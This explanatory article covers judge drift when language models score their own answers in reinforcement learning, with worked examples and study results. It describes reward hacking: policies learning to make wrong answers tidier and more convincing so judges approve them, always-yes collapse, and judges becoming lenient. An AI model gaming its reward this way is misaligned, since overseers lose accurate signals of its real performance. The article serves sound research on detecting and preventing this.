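# Preventing Judge Drift When Language Models Train on Their Own Judgments

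## How a model is trained on its own judgments

In self-rewarding training, a language model scores its own answers and then learns from the scores. This is a form of post-training, the stage that comes after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

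The policy is the model that writes the answers. The judge is whatever assigns each answer a number, called the reward. A reward model is a judge with its own weights, trained separately from the policy. A verifier is a judge that returns only a verdict of correct or incorrect. It may be a few lines of code that compare a final number with an answer key, or a language model that reads a solution and outputs "yes" or "no". In self-rewarding training, the policy and the judge are the same network given different prompts.

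Using a model as the grader is attractive because human grading is slow and expensive. But if the scores are wrong, the policy learns the errors, and in the self-rewarding case the weights that learned those errors also produce the next round of scores.

### Turning scores into weight updates

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out its standard form. A reward model $r$ learns to predict the human choices, on the assumption that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. Here $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%.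 The policy $\pi$ then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. According to Rafailov and colleagues, one reason for the penalty is that it keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. The standard method therefore already assumes that a judge is accurate only on a limited range of answers.

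Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best policy, and rearranging the formula for that policy expresses the reward through the policy itself, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$:

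$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Each update makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks opposite to the judge's labels. The loss treats those labels as correct. If the judge mislabels a pair that the policy ranks correctly, the loss weights that pair heavily, as if the policy had made a serious mistake.

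Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works from scores instead of pairs. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, the judge scores them all, and each answer $i$ receives an "advantage":

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Every word-piece in an answer gets that answer's advantage, which makes the answer more probable if positive and less probable if negative. A cap limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and a KL penalty again holds the policy near a reference. Earlier methods trained a second large network to estimate how well the policy should do on each question. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with 64 answers per question and a reward model as the judge raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of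 school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

A group of four answers is enough to show how a judge's mistake affects the advantages. The question is 17 × 24, and the correct answer is 408. The table gives the advantages under an accurate judge and under a judge that wrongly approves one answer.

| Answer | Accurate score | Advantage | Lenient score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
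| 408 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 48 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

One false approval, and training now reinforces 398 exactly as strongly as 408. The right answer also loses some of its credit. If the judge approves all four, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the policy nothing. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, which is why implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.)

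Only the differences between scores within a group count, and their absolute size hardly matters because they are divided by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a faint preference among four bad answers can affect training as much as a clear difference in quality. Groups with no difference in correctness are common. In the experiments of *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which tests learned judges that estimate the probability of an answer being correct, 57% of groups had either all eight answers right or all eight wrong. An exact verifier gives no signal in such a group, while a judge with graded scores still gives one, which may help or harm training. Some researchers drop the division because it gives more weight to questions on which the answers barely vary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*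 (2025) notes that questions the policy almost always fails then count for less, even though a rare success on them is very informative.

### Answer keys, and tasks without them

The safest judge is a check that a computer can carry out exactly. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. Adding a reward model's scores to the exact check made results worse, seemingly because the scores mostly added noise. Even with exact checking, when the researchers loosened the KL penalty and the policy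 moved further from its starting point, its average score usually fell across all evaluations, including those it had not trained on.

Most tasks people give a language model, such as writing a short story, giving advice or summarizing a long report, have no answer key, and no program can check whether a response is correct. Post-training on these tasks therefore needs a judge that has learned what good answers look like. The judge can be a reward model fitted to human preferences or a language model prompted to grade answers, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) surveys the variants of this approach. The judge can score each answer alone (pointwise), choose between two (pairwise) or rank a whole list (listwise), with or without a reference answer to compare against.

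These formats can give conflicting results. A model may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then choose B when comparing the two directly. It may also pick A over B and B over C, but not A over C. Li and colleagues add that the wording of the judging prompt can shift the results, and that judges may inherit biases from their training text. These problems are more serious in a training loop than in a comparison of finished models, because the optimiser will move the policy towards whatever the judge overrates.

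Developers of large models still use language models as judges, and some use the policy itself as the judge. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes exact checks for mathematics and code, and a "self-critic reward" for creative writing and open-ended questions, where the model compares pairs of its own outputs against written criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks with the policy network, which evaluates answers against rubrics. Its developers applied reinforcement learning to both the answering and the evaluating, and report that they needed only a small set of human annotations.

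### The loop in Self-Rewarding Language Models

Self-rewarding training takes its name from an experiment that Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University reported in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They used Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023. They argued that a reward model that developers train once and then freeze limits how good the policy can become, and that a judge that improves along with the policy might raise that limit.

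The researchers began with two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The first held 3,200 highly ranked answers to ordinary instructions. The second was for teaching the model to judge answers. Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no written evaluations, so the researchers had an early version of the model write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each answer. They kept an evaluation only where the order of the scores agreed with the human ranking, and they discarded some of the many evaluations that gave a 4. That left 1,630 judging examples. Supervised training on both sets produced the first model, $M_1$.

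From there each iteration ran as follows:

1. A fixed chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of the seed instructions.
2. The current model wrote four candidate answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each candidate from 0 to 5, three times over, and the researchers averaged the three scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became a preference pair. Ties went in the bin.
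5. DPO on these pairs produced the next model.

$M_1$'s verdicts produced 3,964 pairs for training $M_2$, and $M_2$'s verdicts produced 6,942 pairs for training $M_3$, the final model. In the results below, the baseline is Llama 2 fine-tuned only on the 3,200 answers. The first row shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The second shows results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10.

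| | Baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average answer length | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge agrees with human order of a pair | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers the judge gives 5/5 that humans also ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

Both skills improved, and judging improved without any new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model which gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at following the instruction to grade. That is plausible, but most of the gain in pairwise agreement came from the human-ranked examples, which raised it by 13.6 points before any self-judging. Two rounds of self-judging added 3.0 more. One of the five judging measures, in the table's last row, fell between $M_2$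 and $M_3$.

In a side experiment, the researchers left out the seed examples of judging and started from the baseline. The model often failed to produce a score in the right format, and the scores it did produce mostly converged on 4. Tied scores yield no pairs. The first iteration produced 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964, the second produced 429 instead of 6,942, and the resulting models performed far worse than those trained with the judging data. Rewording the judging prompt to present the five-point scale as multiple choice lowered the baseline model's agreement with humans from 65.1% to 26.6%.

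The gains in answer quality in the top row are hard to interpret because answers more than doubled in length, and language-model graders are known to favour long answers, as the paper itself notes. The researchers also compared answers blind on 50 prompts and found the same trend as GPT-4, which is some reassurance, although the sample is small. Performance on mathematics and reasoning improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between $M_1$ and $M_3$.

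The researchers tested $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ as judges by comparing their rankings of held-out, human-written answers with human rankings. The training loop, however, depended on how well each model ranked its own answers, which grew longer and changed in style with every round. A judge can stay accurate on the human-written answers while getting worse at ranking its own current output, and the published measurements would not detect this. Human-ranked judging examples entered the training only at the start. After that, the only outside check was Claude 2, another company's model, which the researchers used to decide when to stop each round of training but not to correct the judge. Three iterations in a single setting are too few to tell whether the improvement would have continued, and the paper leaves open whether the policy could learn to exploit its own scoring.

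### Two design choices

Training methods differ in many ways, but two design choices most affect how a judge can go wrong and what can be done about it.

One difference between training setups is whether the judge shares weights with the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and *DeepSeek-V4* it does, so every update to how the model answers also changes how it judges, possibly for the better. In *DeepSeekMath* the judge is a separate reward model, which stays fixed until someone retrains it. *Kimi K2* is less clear, because it presents the model as its own critic but also refers to a "critic model" that receives its own updates.

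The other choice is whether to keep adding outside labels during training. An outside label is any verdict from outside the training loop that developers treat as true, such as a human ranking, an answer key or the result of a software test. Yuan and colleagues used such labels only at the start. Meta-Rewarding, a successor in which the model also grades its own gradings, adds none during training either. Moonshot's developers instead kept updating the critic throughout training, using the policy's latest answers to problems with checkable solutions. They reasoned that better judgment on these problems would carry over to writing and advice, where no such check exists.

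Whether a judge shares weights with the model being trained doesn't determine how often it receives fresh labels. Either kind of judge can receive them at every step or not at all.

### Judge drift and the reward curve

Judge drift is a loss of agreement between the judge's scores and the truth during training. It can happen because the policy learns to produce answers that an unchanged judge overrates (exploitation), because updates to shared weights change how the judge scores answers (rewriting), or because the policy's answers are no longer like those the judge can assess well (staleness).

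The number that developers watch most closely during training is the average reward, and it cannot reveal drift. Suppose the judge is a verifier that pays 1 for each approval. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are truly correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge approves and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it approves. The average reward is

$$R = a\,t+(1-a)\,f.$$

Suppose training starts with half the answers correct, and the judge approves 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.50, and it later rises to 0.74. If the judge has not changed, 80% of answers are now correct and the policy has improved. But if the judge now approves 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, only 40% of answers are correct and the policy has got worse. The reward curve alone cannot determine the share of correct answers and the judge's approval rates for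 correct and wrong answers. Separating these three unknowns requires labels that the judge did not produce.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a setup in which a model's answers to questions about its own solutions determine its reward. Accuracy improved at first, then levelled off. When the researchers kept training well past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions to which the evaluator answered "Yes". Stopping early would have avoided the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires a validation set with known answers.

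Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers fails in the same way. A majority-vote reward gives full marks to any answer that matches the most common answer in its group. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that with this reward, the self-assigned score suddenly jumped just as accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two answers from late in such a run, one to a problem about a sucrose solution and the other to a problem about a spinning wheel. The working reaches the correct 68.4 grams in the first and the correct formula in the second, but both give 0 as the final answer. Because every answer in each group was 0, both received the full reward of 1.0.

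Written criteria do not remove the difficulty, because the policy learns to meet them as the judge used in training applies them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to it.

The reward curve can also mislead when nothing is wrong with training. Under GRPO, if the judge adds the same amount to every score in a group, the average reward rises but the advantages, and therefore the training, do not change. If the judge becomes stricter and more accurate, the curve can fall while the policy improves.

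Not every judge drifts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tuned a judge on answers from four other models, froze it, and used it to train a small policy whose answers the judge had never scored before. The gap between the judge's rewards and the answers' actual correctness stayed flat throughout training, and the judge was slightly too cautious. The researchers measured this by checking all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key withheld from the judge.

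## Three ways the judge goes wrong during training

When a model scores its own answers, the average score can rise because the model writes different answers or because it scores the same answers more generously. The gradient of the average reward has one term for each. Let $\theta$ be the shared weights, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ the score that the same weights assign to that answer. The average reward is a sum over possible answers of probability times score, so the product rule gives

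$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\theta(x,y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]}_{g_1:\ \text{changes the answers}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{g_2:\ \text{changes the scores}}.$$

With a separate judge, the score does not depend on the policy's weights, so $g_2$ is zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *REAL* (2026) that standard derivations of reinforcement learning for language models assume this. Their method, which trains a model to grade text on a numeric scale, deliberately keeps both terms. Its reward is mainly the negative squared error between the model's grade and a known correct grade, so $g_2$ moves the model's grade towards the correct one. In self-judging training, the formula contains no correct grade, so $g_2$ pushes the model to score its current answers higher whether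 or not they are right.

### Why stopping the gradient is not enough

Much training code leaves $g_2$ out. It computes the scores, turns them into advantages and treats the advantages as fixed numbers (a stop-gradient), so the update follows only $g_1$ and never directly pushes the scores up.

But $g_1$ still changes the weights, and the judge runs on those weights. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_1$ changes the average reward by approximately

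$$\eta\,\big(\lVert g_1\rVert^2+g_1\cdot g_2\big).$$

The first part comes from the change in the answers and is never negative. The second comes from the change in the judge. It is positive if learning to write approved answers and learning to approve answers move the weights in similar directions, and the algorithm doesn't keep it at zero. So the model can start grading its own answers more generously as a side effect of ordinary policy training. This side effect can be harmless or even useful. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the judge got better at ranking pairs of human-written answers after each round.

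*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) distinguishes changes in a judge's scores from damage to the judge. Any update to shared weights will shift the scores on a fixed set of examples, and that alone doesn't indicate a problem. The judge is damaged when it loses the ability to rank good examples above bad ones.

Rewriting is visible when the current judge rescores old answers and ranks them less accurately than before. Exploitation and staleness leave the judge unchanged, so they are visible only when the original judge scores new answers. Exploitation makes those scores too high, while staleness can make them too high or too low.

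### The same reward from better answers and from a worse judge

Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the policy is right half the time. The average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The table shows two ways of raising it to 0.62.

| | Answers correct | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Average reward | Gap in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
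| Start | 50% | 90% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Better answers | 60% | 90% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| More lenient judge | 50% | 90% | 34% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The last column is the difference between the two approval rates, $t-f$ in the notation used earlier for the average reward. It matters because it scales the learning signal. Since a constant added to every score does not affect training, the rate at which the judge approves wrong answers drops out, and only the extra approval for being right remains. If the judge's mistakes fall evenly on all wrong answers and all right ones, then

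$$g_1=(t-f)\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expectation is the update that an exact verifier would give. The lenient judge in the table delivers 56% of that update where the original delivered 70%, so training has lost a fifth of its signal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation recovers very little of the loss, because the standard deviation only falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

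Much later in training, the judge might approve 98% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones. The average reward is now 0.965 and the gap is 0.03. If every question still has even odds of a correct answer, about three quarters of the groups of eight would receive eight approvals and so provide no signal.

Training can still work when the gap is small, as long as it stays positive. In *Soft-SVeRL*, a study of training against learned judges, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) write the gap as $p+q-1$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers approved and $q$ the share of wrong answers rejected. They estimated it for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judging whether responses meet constraints that a program can also check. The gap was only 0.14 when the model judged whole responses and 0.59 when it judged one requirement at a time. Training on the whole-response verdicts still raised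 the policy's score on IFEval, a benchmark of such constraints, from 73.9% to 80.8%. The estimate of 0.14 is probably slightly too low, because the judge sometimes rejected responses for faults in content that the program does not check.

### Exploiting an unchanged judge

Real judges approve some kinds of wrong answers more often than others, and $g_1$ by itself makes those kinds more common. The share of wrong answers that the judge approves therefore rises, even though the judge has not changed.

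Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this with Qwen3, a family of open models, on the GSM8K school word problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train it on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. The model had to reply in a terse format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers that the judge could wrongly accept. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

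The policy and judge share weights in this setup, so training also rewrites the judge, which could have produced the same figures. To rule that out as the whole explanation, Zhou gave the model's wrong answers from before and after training to a frozen copy of the original judge. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing. On a sample of 128 questions, the frozen judge's false approval rate rose from 65% to 89%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 44% to 93%.

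On the full test set, the gap between the judge's approval rates for correct and wrong answers fell from 0.31 to 0.06, almost entirely because the judge approved more wrong answers. It still approved about 96% of correct answers, so checking only those would not have revealed the problem.

The new errors also misled judges that were not used in the training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. The falsely approved answers were neatly laid out and, on average, shorter than before, with mistakes in the arithmetic. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key and kept everything else the same, the judge's approval rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by three points, which shows that the reward caused the inflation, not DPO.

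The judge's approval rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate policy has less to gain this way. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points after training. Even policies with low accuracy did not always exploit the judge. In a repeat with a Gemma policy, two of five runs showed no inflation. Separate reward models have the same weakness, which researchers call over-optimisation.

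### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues at Cohere reported the best-known failure of a judge that shares weights with the policy. They trained the company's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". Another model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions, and the reward grew with the share that the judge answered "yes". The researchers could compare the training reward with real performance because a program can check the constraints in the IFEval benchmark exactly.

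In one run, the policy judged its own responses with no protection against drift. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 and ended far below the untrained model's score. Dash and colleagues call this failure always-yes collapse, in which the judge answers "yes" to almost every question about almost every response, so bad responses get nearly full marks.

The published curve for this run shows the benchmark score but not how fast false approvals rose. The researchers describe the curve as consistent with always-yes collapse. A judge that approves everything gives no training signal, which by itself would leave the policy roughly where it was. The 19-point loss suggests that training reinforced bad responses before the judge reached that point, perhaps while it was lenient but still rejected some responses.

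Dash and colleagues give two explanations, correlated priors and gradient coupling. With correlated priors, the judge starts with the same biases as the writer, so it may most overrate the responses that the model produces most easily. Gradient coupling occurs when the judge and writer share weights. Training can then raise the measured reward by making the responses better or the judge more permissive, and the objective does not distinguish between the two.

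Gradient coupling describes the objective, which contains both $g_1$ and $g_2$. The researchers optimised the policy with GRPO, which ordinarily treats scores as fixed numbers. When it does, the update does not follow $g_2$, and the coupling has to work through the side effect described above.

A second run helps separate the explanations. Dash and colleagues also used the initial policy as a fixed judge, which has the same biases as the writer but does not change during training. IFEval ended at 73.8% after 200 steps, almost where it began. Shared biases were apparently enough to make the judge useless for training, but the large loss appeared only when the judge could change too. The comparison is loose because the two scores come from different points in training. The researchers later stabilised the shared judge, in part by training it on labelled examples.

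Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, provide more direct evidence that shared biases do harm. They studied rewards based on agreement among a model's own answers, including the majority vote. Suppose six of ten answers give the same wrong result and two are correct. The vote gives full marks to the six and nothing to the two, so eight of the ten rewards are wrong. If the policy becomes more confident in its mistake, so that eight answers give the wrong result and two are still correct, all ten rewards are wrong. On arithmetic problems, reward errors accumulated over training, and a growing share of them gave credit to wrong answers. Replacing the vote with a judge weakened the link between reward and confidence overall, but the link could stay strong on wrong answers.

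Tan and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the errors matters. They took exact rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, added a constant amount of error, and varied the split between undeserved credit and undeserved rejection. Undeserved credit, the error a judge makes when it drifts towards "yes", did more damage. The simple formula for the learning signal does not predict this, because approving 14 percentage points more of the wrong answers shrinks the gap exactly as much as rejecting 14 points more of the correct ones. In their analysis, rejecting a correct answer weakens the push in the right direction, while approving a wrong one gives that answer a positive advantage.

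### Comparing a shared judge with a frozen one

Measuring the effect of sharing weights between policy and judge requires training the same policy twice, once with a judge that changes along with it and once with a fixed judge. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts, using GPT-5 as the trusted evaluator. The researchers flipped some of the judge's labels so that the first update was equally bad in both versions. After that, one version kept judging with its current weights and the other used a frozen judge.

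Self-reward fidelity measures the amount of corruption as the rate at which the model's verdicts on its own current answers agree with the trusted evaluator's. When fidelity was reduced to 72.1%, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points after the shared first update if the judge kept changing, but by 0.1 points if it was frozen. At 17.0% fidelity, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points. When the same model answers and judges, a bad update makes it a worse judge, and its labels then make the next update worse.

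The loop can also improve the model. Without any flipped labels, answer quality in the shared version rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds, and fidelity rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. Sharing weights seems to amplify the effects of both good and bad judging in the first rounds.

Chen and Pan ran the most careful comparison, although on image generators. Some recent image models can both interpret and produce pictures, so they can score their own output. The main experiments use Scale-RAE, which joins a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to a 2.4-billion-parameter image generator. The language model receives a picture's internal representation and a question about whether the picture matches the prompt. The picture's score is how strongly the model favours the word "yes" in response.

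The experiment varies the judge and the reward, giving four versions. The judge either shares the weights being trained or stays frozen at the original weights. The reward is either this judgment of meaning or a control score that measures how well the model can remove noise it has added to its picture. All four versions train the same number of weights for 2,000 update steps, with five random seeds each. Every version uses a stop-gradient, so no update follows $g_2$.

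The researchers used three independent image scorers to track quality during training and two benchmarks to measure the final result. GenEval tests whether the right objects appear as requested, and DPG-Bench checks the image against many separate details of the prompt. Before training, the researchers also prepared 300 test cases, each with a prompt, a picture that fits it and one that does not. The judge's AUC on these cases is the probability that it scores the fitting picture higher, so guessing at random would give 0.5.

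| Judgment of meaning | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval (points) | −7.6 | −9.4 |
| Change in DPG-Bench (points) | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| Judge's AUC before training | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Judge's AUC after training | 0.812 | 0.630 |

The frozen column shows what can go wrong even when the judge's weights never change. Self-assigned reward rose and outside quality fell in all five runs. The pictures remained typical by the original model's standards and nearly as varied as before, but they departed from their prompts in details. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. Three people compared 100 pairs of pictures without knowing which model had made them. When they had a preference, they chose the original model's picture as the better match to the prompt 68% of the time against the frozen-judge version and 74%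 against the shared-judge version. They had no detectable preference on how well the pictures were rendered.

The AUC gives the clearest evidence of rewriting. The frozen judge's AUC stays constant because neither the judge nor the test cases change. The shared judge's AUC fell in all five runs, to between 0.610 and 0.669, and it fell most on pictures that nearly fit the prompt. The gap between rising self-reward and falling outside scores was also larger in every shared run than in any frozen run, which would happen by chance 1 time in 252.

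With the control score, GenEval changed by only 0.3 points under the frozen judge and 0.2 under the shared one, although the pictures became much less varied. Sharing weights therefore does not cause this failure with every reward.

About four fifths of the GenEval loss occurred with the judge frozen, so most of that damage did not require rewriting the judge. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found hardly any further loss under a frozen judge unless the initial corruption was extreme. The results may differ because three rounds of preference training give a policy much less opportunity to exploit a fixed judge's weak spots than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, though the tasks and judges differ too. Freezing the judge prevents rewriting but still allows exploitation, which is why Chen and Pan's repair combines a locked judge with occasional outside scores.

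### A frozen judge goes stale

A frozen judge can also become less reliable as the policy trains. Chen and Pan measured the Spearman correlation between the frozen judge's ranking of the policy's current pictures and the ranking by the three outside scorers, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The median over the five runs fell from 0.76 at the start to 0.18 at the end. The judge's AUC on the old test cases stayed at 0.812 throughout, so those cases did not reveal that it had become nearly uninformative about the pictures it was scoring.

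Chen and Pan call this staleness, and it fits the definition, but the experiment does not fully separate it from exploitation. The policy was trained against the same judge whose agreement they measured, so training had been pushing it toward that judge's errors. A cleaner test would be to train the policy on a different reward and measure whether the unused judge's accuracy fell as much.

One response is to update the judge periodically on the policy's latest output. Chen and Pan tested a version that needs no outside labels. They trained the policy for five consecutive rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they updated the judge on current pictures it had labelled itself, then froze it again. Agreement recovered after each update but decayed again within the following round. The recoveries also weakened, and the median peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

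This is expected. The judge can learn from its own labels what the new pictures look like, but not which of its verdicts are wrong, so its mistaken verdicts become training targets. These results do not count against updating on outside labels, which is a different procedure.

Chen and Pan repeated part of the work on a second image generator, Show-o2. Training it on self-assigned reward, with the judge frozen after a short warm-up, lowered its scores by 3.6 points on GenEval and 2.9 on DPG-Bench. Chen and Pan ran the full comparison of shared and frozen judges only on Scale-RAE. In language models, Zhou's results with a frozen judge support the finding on exploitation, and those of Zhu and colleagues support the finding that a changing judge adds to the damage. Neither study tested a judge updated on its own labels between rounds, so the evidence for the fading recoveries comes from one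 image generator and three random seeds.

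## Measuring whether the judge still tracks the truth

Checking a judge during training means comparing its verdicts with labels it did not produce. The result depends heavily on which answers are labeled, because a judge can look unchanged on answers written before training but fail badly on the policy's current answers.

### Old answers and new answers

The check that takes the least work uses a fixed probe set. Developers label some answers before training, and the current judge rescores them at intervals. Suppose a judge approves every correct answer, but rejects wrong answers only when their working is careless and approves them when it is tidy. The probe set holds 100 answers that the policy wrote at the start. During training, the policy learns to write tidily without getting any more answers right. The judge then approves more of the policy's wrong answers, but its scores on the probe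 set stay the same.

| | Probe set | Policy's answers at the start | Policy's answers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong, careless working | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong, tidy working | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Judge agrees with the labels | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Wrong answers approved | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Average reward | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The judge never changed, so it still scores 95% on the probe set at the end of training, but it judges only 60% of the policy's current answers correctly. Chen and Pan's frozen image judge failed in the same way.

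Rescoring a fixed probe set is useful only when the judge's weights change, as they do when the judge shares them with the policy. Since the answers stay the same, any drop in accuracy comes from the judge. Measuring the judge's agreement with labels on the policy's current answers shows how accurate the policy's actual rewards are, but a drop can come from a change in either the judge or the answers, and each check requires labeling new answers.

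### Two kinds of error

Several common measures are combinations of the same two quantities. As before, let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge approves and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it approves. Then

$$u=(1-a)\,f \qquad\text{and}\qquad v=a\,(1-t)$$

are the shares of all answers that the judge wrongly approves and wrongly rejects. The gap between average reward and true accuracy is $u-v$, and the judge's agreement with the truth is $1-u-v$.

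The gap can therefore be zero even when the judge is useless. If half the answers are correct and the judge decides by coin flip, average reward and accuracy are both 0.5. Measuring agreement with the truth would reveal this problem, but agreement can also mislead when most answers are correct. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that approves 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones agrees with the truth 90% of the time. A judge that approves everything has the same agreement rate, but the policy can learn nothing from it.

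Measuring $t$ and $f$ separately avoids both problems. In the earlier analysis, their difference scaled the learning signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the corresponding result that, in GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by $(t-f)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $t-f$ is negative, training reinforces wrong answers.

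The false-approval rate $f$ is the harder of the two rates to estimate when the policy is good, because few of the policy's answers are wrong. At 90% accuracy, 200 labelled answers contain about 20 wrong ones, so the standard error of $f$ can be as large as 11 percentage points.

An average can also hide where the false approvals fall. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on code, with real but incomplete test suites as the judge. The suites separated good programs from bad ones on average, and false approvals did not grow during training in any of the three model families. Yet in a run whose overall results looked harmless, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that static analysis could have flagged beforehand. Developers would miss this unless they broke down false approvals by type of task.

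### Calibration on the policy's own answers

Some judges return a probability instead of a verdict. Such a judge is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, sorts answers into bins by score and averages the absolute difference between the mean score and the share correct in each bin.

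*Calibrated Decision Rewards* measured whether the judge still tracked the truth on the policy's own answers throughout training. The comparison judge used the same 27-billion-parameter base model, but took its score from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. The researchers calibrated both judges on the same 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze them.

| On 25,600 answers per training run | Decision judge | Comparison judge |
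|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score (mean squared error) | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average reward minus accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
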